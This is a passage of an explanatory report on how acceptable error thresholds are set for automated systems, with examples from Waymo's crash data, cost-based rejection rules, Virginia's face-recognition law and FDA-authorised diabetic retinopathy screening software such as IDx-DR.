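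| Crashes with a reported injury, per million miles | Human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 0.56 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 0.86 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 0.52 |
| Atlanta | 6.44 | 0.81 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 0.67 |
| All areas | 3.77 | 0.67 |

A driverless car with three injury crashes per million miles would be more than twice as safe as San Francisco's drivers but considerably more dangerous than Phoenix's. Waymo's cars have a lower rate than local drivers in all five areas compared. Overall, they had 82% fewer injury crashes, 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death (about 3, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers).

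The reductions vary by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were down 96%, from an expected 404 to 15. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%, and crashes that injured cyclists were down 86%. Injury crashes in which one vehicle ran into the back of another fell by only 48%, from an expected 169 to 88, and make up about half of the injury crashes that remain. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so the 88 include any in which a human driver hit one of its cars from behind.

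These results depend on how crashes are counted. Waymo has to report every injury crash, but about 32% of injury crashes between human drivers never reach the police, so the company raises the human rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. The figures for airbags and serious injuries aren't adjusted this way, so they probably understate Waymo's advantage. On the other hand, Waymo counts an injury as serious only if a police report confirms it, and it can't always get the report in time.

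A fleet's record counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so it should be compared with the number of human-driven vehicles that crash, not the number of crashes. American drivers have 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but because most crashes involve more than one vehicle, 3.3 vehicles crash per million miles. Using the first figure would make the fleet look about 1.7 times as bad as it is.

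Waymo's lead may hold against better drivers, but the evidence is partial. A separate study of insurance claims over 25 million miles found that Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, which have better safety features. The evidence for sober, attentive drivers is only indirect. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is 18% of the local average, so careful drivers would need to have injury crashes less than a fifth as often as the average driver to match it. That seems unlikely, but nobody has the mileage data to rule it out. There are also no public figures for taxi and ride-hailing drivers, the people Waymo's cars most directly replace.

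The record has some gaps. None of the cities gets much snow, and because deaths are rare, Waymo has not driven enough miles to compare them separately. The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo does not treat the comparison as an acceptance threshold. It approves each new version before release, using simulations and other tests, and the crash record then shows whether those tests were strict enough. A crash rate could hardly be the condition for a first release, because the cars drive the miles needed to measure it only afterwards.

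### Is parity enough?

If automated cars were exactly as safe as the average driver, replacing human drivers would save nobody. The British Act therefore also requires the roads to be safer with the vehicles than without them. A margin above parity also allows for the uncertainty of a small test. An overall injury rate can hide a change in who gets hurt. A car that injured fewer passengers but more pedestrians could reach parity, and pedestrians would have good reason to object. A fault in one version of the software can affect every car that runs it, whereas human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently.

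The public may want a margin too. When the previous British government consulted on its proposal for the careful and competent standard, 56% of respondents were in favour and 39% were against. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard. People who answer consultations are not a representative sample, though. *Automated vehicles* also cites a survey by the consultancy DG Cities, which found that making the cars safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support, although safety was not a priority for many respondents.

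The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* reports on six workshops where members of the public discussed the standard at length. They gave it moderate support, and more once they understood that it was higher than average driving. Many found the phrase ambiguous, and one suggested using the advanced driving test instead. Participants tended to describe good driving in terms of behaviour rather than statistics, so their answers don't translate easily into a figure such as "twice as safe".

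The main argument against a large margin is that people die while everyone waits for a better system. Waymo cites a study by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which found that releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. Waymo has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is easy to check with invented numbers.

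Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year on roads where automated cars could replace them all at once. Cars that are 10% safer would save 100 lives a year, so waiting five years for cars that are 50% safer would result in 500 more deaths. If the cars already on the road would also have become 50% safer by then, waiting would not save any more lives later.

But suppose early release leaves the cars stuck at 10%, perhaps because a bad crash turns the public against them or because the developer loses its reason to improve. The cars that arrive after five years then save 400 more lives a year than the early ones, and make up for the lives lost to the delay in 15 months. The argument for early release depends heavily on whether release speeds up or slows down the cars' improvement. It also assumes that the cars are already safer than the drivers they replace.

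The British government favours earlier release. Its draft sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would allow a higher one. The government argues that nobody has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that going beyond the UN rules would delay the safety benefits.

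## Weighing the cost of each kind of error

A human error rate measures how often people make mistakes at a job, but not how much harm each kind of mistake does. For example, a smoke alarm that stays silent during a fire can kill people, which is far worse than the nuisance of a false alarm over burnt toast. Using decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, an analyst can assign a value to the harm from each kind of error and work out when acting would do less harm than doing nothing.

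### From two costs to a threshold

Suppose a bank's system estimates the probability p that a payment is fraudulent. Blocking an honest payment is a false alarm and costs F. Letting a fraudulent one through is a miss and costs M. If the system blocks the payment, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because there is a 1 − p chance that the payment is honest. If it lets the payment through, the expected cost is p × M. Blocking is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to

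p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so the bank should block any payment with more than a 10% chance of being fraudulent. About nine in ten of the payments it blocks close to that threshold will be honest, but blocking them all still costs no more than letting them all through.

Only the ratio of the costs matters, so costs of $100 and $900 give the same threshold as $1 and $9. The formula also gives the cost ratio implied by a threshold. A bank that blocks payments with more than a 50% estimated chance of fraud is treating the two errors as equally costly, even if nobody there has thought about it. Lowering the threshold to 2% treats a miss as 49 times as costly as a false alarm.

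This is an operating threshold, and even a system that uses the best one may be too inaccurate to be worth having. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 payments are fraudulent. Blocking nothing costs $450 and blocking everything costs $950. A system that misses 10 frauds and blocks 95 honest payments costs $90 plus $95, or $185, so the bank gains from it if it costs less than $265 to run. The acceptance threshold is a limit on total cost. At $9 per miss and $1 per false alarm, the cost of errors plus the running costs must be less than $450 per 1,000 payments. If the bank already has a system that costs it $200, the limit falls to $200. As with Finley's tornado forecasts, accuracy would be a poor guide, because the new system handles 89.5% of payments correctly, while blocking nothing handles 95% correctly.

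### Passing a case to a person

Many systems have a third option of asking someone. In a 1957 paper reprinted in Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977), C. K. Chow of the Burroughs Corporation worked out when a machine should do this. Chow was designing machines to read printed characters and wanted them to be able to reject a smudged character instead of guessing.

Chow's method assigns a cost to every combination of true character and decision. Misreading a 4 as an asterisk may be less serious than misreading it as a 9, presumably because someone would notice an asterisk in a sum of money. The machine calculates the expected cost of each possible reading, and of rejecting the character for review, and picks the option with the lowest. If every misreading costs the same and correct readings cost nothing, the machine rejects a character when the chance of error exceeds the cost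 of a review divided by the cost of an error.

If a review costs $2 and an error costs $50, the machine should send a case for review when its chance of error is above 4%. At a 3% chance of error, skipping the review costs $1.50 on average, and at 10% it costs $5. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general version for errors of different sizes, in which the system hands over a case whenever the expected loss reaches the cost of rejection, which here is the $2 review. A 1% chance of a $500 error therefore justifies a review, because the expected loss is $5.

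Chow also considered a machine with a fixed quota of rejections and no stated costs. The best rule still rejects cases whose chance of error is above a cut-off, which is now set to fill the quota. An office with few reviewers may therefore be putting a price on errors without realising it. If its staff only have time to review cases with more than a 10% chance of error, and each review costs $2, the office is acting as if an error cost $20.

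Chow's later paper *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different cut-offs. Suppose that raising the cut-off from 4% to 5% lets the machine accept another 1,000 characters. Each has a 4% to 5% chance of being wrong, so the machine will misread about 45. Adding up these steps from a cut-off of zero gives the total error rate without anyone checking the answers, though the result is only as accurate as the machine's probabilities.

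These calculations assume that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer gets 3% of cases wrong, a review costs $2 plus 3% of $50, or $3.50, and the system should hand over a case only when its own chance of error is above 7%. In general, the cut-off is the original 4% plus the reviewer's error rate, so a reviewer who gets 10% wrong raises it to 14%. This means the error rate on the cases that reach the reviewer, which is probably higher than usual because the system passes on the hardest ones. A reviewer who approves whatever the system suggests is wrong as often as the system, so the review adds $2 per case without preventing any errors.

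When false alarms and misses have different costs, the option of human review creates two cut-offs. In the bank example, a false alarm costs $1 and a miss costs $9. Suppose a perfect review costs 45 cents. Reviewing is then cheaper than letting a payment through if the chance of fraud is above 5%, and cheaper than blocking it if the chance is below 55%. The bank should let through everything below 5%, block everything above 55%, and send the rest to a person.

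### When the probabilities are wrong

All of these rules depend on the system's estimate of its own chance of error. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) notes that this chance is hard to estimate, especially with deep neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. If a system estimates a 3% chance of error when the real chance is 10%, it keeps cases at an average cost of $5 each when a $2 review would have caught the errors.

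The estimates don't have to be exact. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a review is treated as a fifth as bad as an error, the system only needs to know whether a "yes" is more than 80% likely to be right, not whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. But mistakes near the cut-off matter. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate cut-off for each category and reports better results on remote-sensing images.

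Cases unlike anything in the training data pose a harder problem. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes these novel cases from ambiguous ones, where the available information doesn't settle the answer. Chow's rule deals with ambiguous cases, but a system may give a wrong answer with high confidence in a novel case, so the developer needs a separate check of how closely each case resembles the training data.

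### Asking users which errors they mind

Many of the consequences of errors fall on users, so a developer can ask them what they would accept. *How Good is 85%?* (Kay, Patel and Kientz, 2015) begins with a device that detected which household appliance was using electricity and was right 85% to 90% of the time. A later version reached 94% after several years of work and significant changes to the hardware. Kay and colleagues wanted a way to find out whether 85% would already have been good enough.

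Kay and colleagues surveyed 50 people about four imaginary applications, each in 16 versions that varied in precision (the share of the system's alarms that are right) and recall (also called sensitivity). In one version of the electricity monitor, the participant uses a clothes dryer ten times. The monitor detects eight of those uses, and twice reports the dryer when something else is running. Participants rated how far they agreed that the accuracy was acceptable, and the researchers estimated how much weight participants gave to precision and recall.

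| Application | Participants in group | Weight on precision | Weight on recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglar alarm that texts the owner | 26 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Electricity monitor | 26 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Tracker for finding colleagues at work | 26 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Burglar alarm that texts the owner | 24 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| Burglar alarm that calls the police | 24 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

The last two rows describe the same alarm with the same errors, but people minded false alarms more when the alarm called the police than when it sent a text. This can change which of two alarms is better. One alarm might catch every intruder but be wrong half the times it goes off, while another never gives a false alarm but misses half the intruders. The model scores each by a weighted geometric mean of precision and recall. If the alarm sends a text, the first scores 0.75 and the second 0.67. If it calls the police,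 the first scores 0.69 and the second 0.72. The police scores are close, and the data don't rule out equal weights for precision and recall in that case, but the difference in weights between texting and calling the police is fairly clear.

The same gain in accuracy also raised acceptance by different amounts for the electricity monitor and the colleague tracker, even though people weighted the two errors alike in both. A developer who found that 85% was acceptable for one of these products couldn't assume it would be acceptable for the other.

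A second survey tested the method on real weather forecasts in Seattle. The 22 participants rated forecasts they already used, then imaginary ones with stated error rates. Most (88%) thought unexpected rain was worse than a forecast of rain that never came. Participants were more forgiving of real forecasts than of imaginary ones with the same accuracy, and less sensitive to differences between them. The model's predictions of their ratings were off by 0.93 points on a seven-point scale, only slightly better than the 1.09 points from always guessing the middle category.

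Kay and colleagues recruited through personal contacts, university mailing lists and Facebook, and they asked mostly about low-risk applications. Their method seems useful for choosing between designs, but less so for deciding how much error is tolerable. The weights show which errors people mind more, but someone still has to decide what share of users must find the product acceptable. The participants also judged the applications as customers, and the survey did not include visitors, who might have to explain themselves to the police after a false alarm.

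### False matches in a large database

Face recognition makes this problem much worse, because the person who suffers from a false match is rarely the one using the system. False matches also increase with the number of people the system searches, since each comparison is another chance of a mistake. A passport gate compares one face with one photograph, while a detective with a picture of an unknown suspect may compare it with millions.

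Suppose the chance of a false match is one in a million for each photograph, half the suspects are in the database, and the system finds 98% of those who are.

| Photographs searched | False matches per search | Share of all matches that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 17% |
| 1 million | 1 | 67% |
| 10 million | 10 | 95% |

The system catches 98% of true cases in every row. As the database grows, police can limit false matches by raising the operating threshold, but the system will then miss more true cases.

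The one-in-a-million rate is hypothetical, and real systems can do much better. The Metropolitan Police's deployment in Ilford compared faces with watchlist photographs roughly 308 million times. An error rate of one in a million would have produced about 308 false alerts, but there were none.

### Virginia's 98% rule

In 2022, Virginia set an accuracy threshold in law for police use of face recognition. Under the Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, police could use only algorithms that had scored "at least 98 percent true positives" on at least one relevant dataset in a test by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The algorithms also had to show "minimal performance variations" between demographic groups.

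Neither the law nor the state's later instructions to police explain why the figure is 98. It was already in a draft that the Virginia General Assembly (2022) considered in February 2022. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) reports that many people consider NIST's evaluation essential to ensuring good technology. That is a reason to require the test, but not to choose a particular pass mark. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Surovell, defended the bill on other grounds. He stressed in WVTF's *The debate over police use of facial recognition technology isn't over* (2022) that it did not authorise constant surveillance, and told Insurance Journal (2022) that police would need corroborating evidence before applying for a warrant.

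Legislators may have set the standard at 98% because existing products had already scored that high. The ACLU of Virginia's opposition letter, *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), objects that the technology's 98% score from NIST does not reflect how police use it in the field. If legislators did adopt an existing score, the standard describes what vendors could do, much like the speech researchers' 10%, but the letter is thin evidence that they did.

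The rule sets no limit on false matches. A system that declared every pair of faces a match would have a true positive rate of 100%. NIST may hold the false match rate fixed when it measures true positives, but the law did not specify what that rate should be, or how large a database the system should be able to search.

The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025), which lists the approved algorithms, is stricter than the law in one way, because it required an algorithm to reach 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's one-to-one test or on three in its one-to-many test. But an algorithm could qualify for police searches through the one-to-one test alone, without reaching 98% in any test of searching. Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) also cites NIST's one-to-one test as its quality assurance.

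Summaries of the law made it sound stricter than it was. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update*, which the state provides for training police and prosecutors, describes the requirement as 98% "across all demographic groups", as Insurance Journal did in 2022. The enacted text required 98% on a dataset and "minimal" variation between groups, but didn't define "minimal". *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a critical article in a Georgetown law journal, points out that one dataset was enough.

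The law reduced the harm from false matches in other ways. *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses*, the section on the State Police, said the model policy must require a second examiner to confirm initial findings. Police could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. These precautions are sensible if most matches are only leads, and they make a high rate of false matches easier to defend. Police could still investigate an innocent person because of a false match.

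Nobody found out whether 98% was high enough. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) was supposed to analyse how the technology performed across demographic groups, but no police department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. In a survey of 154 departments, three said they had used it; two had withheld their data to protect investigations, and the third did not know it had to report. The report therefore made no recommendations, and the 98% rule expired on 1 July 2026. The replacement text for campus police contains no percentage and bars them from buying or using face recognition unless a statute expressly authorises it.

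### Costs that are hard to add up

Weighing the harm from each kind of error could have given Virginia a reason for its number, but the result would have depended on whose harm it counted. In the search of a million photographs, a match has a 33% chance of being right. If a false lead only wastes some of a detective's time, and missing a suspect is nine times worse, the police should follow up any match with more than a 10% chance of being right. If a false lead can end in the arrest of an innocent person, and that is nine times worse than missing a suspect, the threshold is 90% and the match falls far short. Adding the harms together also hides how they are distributed, since the policy with the least total harm can still put nearly all of it on a few people who gain nothing from the system.

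Some errors have no agreed cost. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that error costs are usually unknown in practice. This is true even for ordinary business errors, and the cost of a wrongful arrest or a missed cancer is harder still to estimate. An analyst can at least test how much the disagreement matters. If one person thinks a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm and another thinks it is 19 times as bad, their thresholds for acting are 20% and 5%. They will disagree about whether to act on a case with a 10% chance of being true, but both would act on one with a 30% chance.

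Rare disasters can make up most of the average cost of errors without appearing in a test. If an AI agent makes a $50 mistake in 1% of its tasks, those mistakes add 50 cents to the average cost of a task. If each task also has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 million loss, that adds another $10, or 95% of the total. A test of 10,000 tasks has only about a 1% chance of including such a loss, so the tester would almost certainly report an average of about 50 cents. If the real chance is one in ten million, the disaster adds $1 instead of $10. Whether the agent is worth using therefore depends mainly on a probability that the test can't measure.

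Averaging also gives one loss of $10 million the same weight as 200,000 losses of $50. A company with $5 million in the bank could absorb the small losses over several years, but the large one would bankrupt it. This is a good reason to limit severe errors separately, as Rabanser and colleagues do for AI agents and clinical trials do by setting a minimum sensitivity. The cost formula can still guide the choice between ordinary errors within those limits.

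## Medical AI: expert consensus, trial endpoints and earlier devices

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best when doctors find this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, before the patient notices it, so several countries regularly screen people with diabetes. Doctors agreed on limits for screening errors in the 1990s, when people did all the screening. Software can now screen patients without a doctor looking at the pictures of their eyes, and its makers have had to satisfy regulators through clinical trials or comparisons with devices already on sale.

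### A meeting in Exeter

The best-known British standard comes from a British Diabetic Association meeting in Exeter. Gibbins, Owens and colleagues (1998), in *Practical application of the European Field Guide in screening for diabetic retinopathy*, report that it called for a sensitivity of at least 80%, a specificity of 95%, and technical failures in no more than 5% of cases. They date the meeting to 1994, while Scanlon (2017), in *The English National Screening Programme for diabetic retinopathy 2003–2016*, dates it to 1995. Scanlon's article also labels both the 80% and the 95% as "specificity", which must be a mistake.

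Neither account explains how the clinicians arrived at 80%, a stricter threshold than some modelling at the time supported. Gibbins and colleagues cite a computer model of insulin-dependent diabetes in which a sensitivity of 60% gave the best value for money, while raising it to 80% added little benefit. The model assumed that doctors would re-examine everyone with known retinopathy every six months.

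Australia settled on the lower figure, a minimum sensitivity of 60%. In *Guidelines for the Management of Diabetic Retinopathy*, Mitchell, Foran and colleagues (2008) write that the sensitivity a screening test needs "cannot be defined unequivocally", but they accept 60% because a mild case missed at one visit would probably be found at the next. If each screening catches 60% of cases and the misses are independent, 40% of cases remain undetected after one visit, 16% after two and 6% after three. At 80% sensitivity, the figures are 20%, 4% and 1%.

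The argument holds only if patients come back before the disease has done much harm. It also fails if the same case is hard to detect every time, for example because the damage lies outside the photographed area. Gibbins and colleagues mention a later simulation in which the time between screenings could make a significant difference at sensitivities between 52% and 67%.

Specificity matters mainly because each false alarm takes up an appointment with an eye specialist, and Britain had too few specialists to screen everyone. According to Scanlon, England screened 2.14 million people in the year to 2016. If two million of them had no disease that needed referral, a specificity of 95% would mean 100,000 unnecessary referrals a year, and 90% would mean 200,000. This is a good reason to want a high specificity, but it doesn't show that the threshold should be 95%.

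Human screeners had trouble meeting the full standard. Gibbins and colleagues tested general practitioners, optometrists and diabetes specialists on patients from four Welsh practices, and compared their results with those of trained graders at a London hospital. When they read photographic slides, every group caught more than 80% of sight-threatening cases, from 87% for general practitioners to 97% for a specially trained optometrist. But no group reached a specificity of 95%. General practitioners who examined eyes with an ophthalmoscope came closest, at 94%, but they caught only 66% of cases. Gibbins and colleagues still concluded that trained general practitioners and optometrists could provide an effective service. In Norway, *Sensitivity and specificity of Norwegian optometrists' evaluation of diabetic retinopathy* (Sundling, Gulbrandsen and Straand, 2013) found that only 5% of the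 optometrists who responded met both limits.

Some of the difficulty comes from unreadable photographs. The English programme sends these patients for a specialist examination, so counting them as positive results is reasonable. Scanlon notes that studies have reached 95% specificity when they left such patients out, but found it harder when they included them. The Exeter figures allow no margin for misreadings if these patients are included. If 5% of healthy patients have unreadable photographs and each counts as a false alarm, specificity falls to 95% before anyone misreads a picture.

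The sensitivity figure also depends on how severe the disease must be to count as a case. Scanlon reports that when the English programme chose which grades of retinopathy to refer, it accepted an 11.3% risk that a patient who was not referred would develop proliferative retinopathy, an advanced form in which new blood vessels grow, before the next screening a year later. The alternative carried a 6.2% risk. Both figures apply to patients at particular grades, not to everyone screened. A programme that refers only more advanced disease will probably report a higher sensitivity with the same cameras and staff, because advanced disease is easier to see.

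### From human screeners to software

Some developers of automated screening adopted the standards written for people. *Automated Multi-Lesion Detection for Referable Diabetic Retinopathy in Indigenous Health Care* states that software must reach 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity to be clinically useful. It attributes these figures to the St Vincent Declaration, a European statement of goals for diabetes care, although Gibbins and colleagues had found no such standard in the European screening protocols. The paper concludes that its software meets the more lenient Australian standard, but the software's specificity for one type of damage was 88.9%, just below that standard's range of 90% to 95%.

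The company IDx did not use the Exeter figures for IDx-DR, which in 2018 became the first AI the FDA authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician checking the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic take two photographs of each eye. The software recommends either a referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months, unless the pictures are too poor to judge.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial behind the FDA's decision. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the data were final. In 2017, the researchers enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care clinics. Clinic staff who had never photographed eyes took the pictures for IDx-DR after four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider, stereoscopic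 pictures of the same patients, and three experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these pictures.

The researchers could fully analyse 819 people. IDx-DR detected 173 of the 198 with more than mild retinopathy and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. The main results differ slightly from these raw proportions because they come from a statistical model, which also corrects specificity for the extra high-risk patients the researchers recruited to find enough cases.

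| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Value IDx had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Value in the alternative hypothesis | 85% | 82.5% |
| Main result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |
| Result if every ungraded patient was an error | 80.7% | 89.8% |

### Which number did the trial have to beat?

Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR exceeded its endpoints of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity, which they had discussed with the FDA. But the confidence interval for sensitivity extends down to 81.8%, so the true figure could well be below 85%.

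The paper's methods section defines success for IDx as rejecting two hypotheses: that sensitivity was below 75%, and that specificity was below 77.5%. Each test could have at most a 2.5% chance of passing a system whose true performance was no better than the threshold. The figures of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity come from the alternative hypotheses, which researchers use to work out how many people to enrol. If the true sensitivity was 85%, a trial with 149 affected patients would have at least an 85% chance of rejecting the hypothesis that it was below 75%.

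The trial found 198 affected patients. With that many, IDx-DR had to detect about 81% of them to rule out a sensitivity of 75%, and about 90% to rule out 85%. It detected 87%, enough for the first but not the second. It would have passed the stricter test for specificity, because the confidence interval there starts well above 82.5%.

The FDA's review, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* (2018) reproduces, calls 85% and 82.5% "performance thresholds" and does not mention the lower figures, 75% and 77.5%. Someone who read only the review would probably think the trial had proved more than it did.

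According to both the review and the paper, 85% and 82.5% reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers" and regulatory requirements set in advance, but neither explains the requirements. Enrolment is an odd basis for a safety standard. With more patients, a trial can distinguish between values that are closer together. The two sensitivity figures are ten points apart and the two specificity figures only five, probably because patients without the disease are much easier to find. A company that could recruit more people with retinopathy could therefore have committed to ruling out a sensitivity closer to 85%.

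If IDx-DR was wrong about all 40 people whose images the reading centre did not fully grade, its sensitivity in the trial was 80.7%, with a confidence interval whose lower bound was 76.7%. That lower bound is still above the 75% that IDx had to rule out, but the headline claim that sensitivity exceeded 85% would no longer hold.

### What happens to the people it misses

The FDA's case for accepting the misses resembles the Australian one. The agency noted in its review that retinopathy progresses slowly, so later screenings give more chances to find it. It also expected eye specialists to find some of the cases IDx-DR missed, at the annual visits doctors already recommend to check for other diseases.

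This reasoning is weaker than it looks, because IDx-DR was mainly meant to reach people who don't have regular eye examinations. Abràmoff and colleagues report that fewer than half of people with diabetes follow the recommended schedule. Someone who has skipped eye appointments for years and then gets a reassuring result at the local clinic may well skip the next one too.

Most of the 25 people IDx-DR missed had earlier disease, for which a year's delay does less harm. It flagged all 16 people with proliferative retinopathy, and 28 of the 29 whose photographs showed swelling that threatened the centre of their vision. A separate scan, which is better at detecting swelling, found 19 people with swelling at the centre of the retina, and IDx-DR flagged 16 of them.

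Of the 238 people IDx-DR flagged, 65 (27%) did not have more than mild retinopathy. The FDA saw no significant risk in these false alarms, because an unnecessary referral only leads to an examination the patient should have every year anyway. That may help explain why its specificity figure was so much lower than Exeter's. In England, screening is meant to spare most patients a visit to a specialist, so each false alarm adds to the specialists' work.

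In terms of the previous section's cost formula, the FDA treated the cost of each error as low but did not put a value on either. According to the review, IDx's application included no specific information about patients' views.

IDx-DR would meet the Exeter figures for sensitivity and for technical failures, which affected about 4% of patients, but not for specificity. It would meet the Australian standard on all three measures. These comparisons are rough because IDx-DR screens for a milder grade of disease than the one at which England refers patients.

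### Ophthalmologists and the laboratory

Abràmoff and colleagues compare IDx-DR's sensitivity of 87% with the 33%, 34% and 73% found in earlier studies of ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly. IDx-DR looks far better than a specialist on those figures, but the trial, unlike the test of MYCIN, did not have doctors assess the same patients.

The results of the earlier studies also vary more widely than these three numbers. Mitchell and colleagues list one study in which ten ophthalmologists caught 32% of cases of any retinopathy, and another in which the figure was 82%. In a third, an ophthalmologist using a slit lamp, a bright-beam microscope that is now the routine method, caught 87% of the cases that needed referral, with a specificity of 95%. IDx-DR has about the same sensitivity as that ophthalmologist and a slightly lower specificity. Some of the variation comes from differences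 in what the doctors had to find, since the lowest figures include very mild disease that would not have led to treatment.

An almost identical version of the software had a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. The share of cases missed in the clinics was about four times as large. Abràmoff and colleagues expected a drop and suggest several reasons for it, including that clinic staff took poorer pictures than experienced photographers would have. The trial also enrolled patients as they came, which avoids some of the bias in a collection of existing images.

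Another reason is that the trial used more detailed images to decide who was ill. In the laboratory, experts made that decision from the same flat images the software used, so disease that the images didn't show could not count as a miss. In the trial, the experts' images covered more than twice as much of the retina and showed swelling in depth. The software may have been no worse at reading photographs than before, but its misses now included disease that the photographs didn't show. IDx-DR would have met a 90% threshold in the laboratory but not in the trial.

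### Rules without a minimum

When the FDA authorised IDx-DR, it created a legal category for software that screens for diseases of the retina. The regulation, which Innolitics reproduces alongside a later FDA decision, requires manufacturers to measure sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use and to report confidence intervals. Manufacturers must also measure how much results vary between users and cameras, and provide training. The regulation sets no minimum for sensitivity or specificity.

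Products in the same category can therefore have different thresholds. AEYE-DS, which the FDA cleared in 2022, had acceptance levels of 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, and scored 93% and 91% in a trial with 531 people (Innolitics, 2022). These levels allow more misses and fewer false alarms than IDx-DR's thresholds of 85% and 82.5%. IDx-DR's main results exceed both AEYE-DS levels. But if the confidence interval for sensitivity also had to lie above 82%, IDx-DR would have narrowly failed, because its interval starts at 81.8%. EyeArt, cleared in 2020, had a sensitivity of at least 92.9% in each group of patients in its trial, and a specificity between 85.2% and 92.0% (Innolitics, 2020).

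The lack of a fixed minimum lets the FDA consider how each product will be used, and a minimum set in 2018 might look too low by now. But without one, a clinic can't assume that two authorised products had to meet the same standard.

### Equivalent to an earlier device

A manufacturer can get a device cleared in the US by showing that it is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale (the predicate). Broadly, the new device must have the same purpose, and any technical differences must not raise new questions about safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer may run a new trial, as the makers of AEYE-DS and EyeArt did, but it can sometimes rely on an earlier one.

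IDx, by then called Digital Diagnostics, updated IDx-DR in this way. The FDA cleared a first update in June 2021, in a letter reproduced by Innolitics (2021). The company stated that the changes did not affect clinical performance and referred back to the original trial. A year later, the FDA cleared version 2.3, which added a component to check whether pictures were good enough to analyse. The company tested this version on stored pictures from the 2017 trial and compared the results with those of version 2.0, which the trial had used.

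| | Version 2.0 | Version 2.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who got a result | 819 of 850 (96.4%) | 809 of 850 (95.2%) |
| Sensitivity among those patients | 173 of 198 (87.4%) | 171 of 195 (87.7%) |
| Specificity among those patients | 556 of 621 (89.5%) | 553 of 614 (90.1%) |
| Sensitivity if every missing result was an error | 173 of 203 (85.2%) | 171 of 203 (84.2%) |

The new version's sensitivity went up even though it detected two fewer people with the disease, because it gave no result for ten more patients and the usual calculation leaves them out. Counting missing results as errors turns the small gain into a small loss. Neither difference is large enough to mean much, and a patient without a result should get a retest or a referral. The new version could also analyse slightly more patients from their first set of pictures, which saves time and eye drops. The FDA's decision seems reasonable,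 but the standard was now version 2.0's performance, and the company did not have to meet the 75% or 85% thresholds again.

Repeated comparisons of this kind can gradually lower a standard. Suppose a regulator accepts each new version if its sensitivity is no more than two percentage points below the previous version's. Five accepted updates could then lower sensitivity from 87% to 77%. Some changes may never reach the regulator, because the FDA's rules also have manufacturers draw up a protocol for deciding which changes are significant enough to need a new submission.

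IDx-DR's record does not show such a decline. The 2022 comparison used the version from the original trial as its baseline, which is the best protection against drift because small losses can't build up unnoticed. But every version is tested on the same 892 patients, so a developer who sees the results may gradually fit the software to them. The stored pictures also can't be used to measure how well today's clinic staff use the camera.

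Losses can also build up when a new method is judged against the current method rather than the disease itself. *The Scanning CONfoCal Ophthalmoscopy foR DIAbetic eye screening (CONCORDIA) study paper 1* explains that a new camera for the English programme must have a high sensitivity compared with the current photographs. The study found that two new cameras had sensitivities of 86% and 77.8% for disease that needs referral. In an earlier study that Scanlon describes, the current method caught 87.8% of the cases that an experienced ophthalmologist found. If the new cameras detected nothing that the current photographs miss, they would catch only about 76% and 68% of the ophthalmologist's cases, both below the Exeter minimum. The real figures may be better, since the graders were not used to the colours in the new pictures and could learn to read them.

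## Service level agreements and the counting of nines

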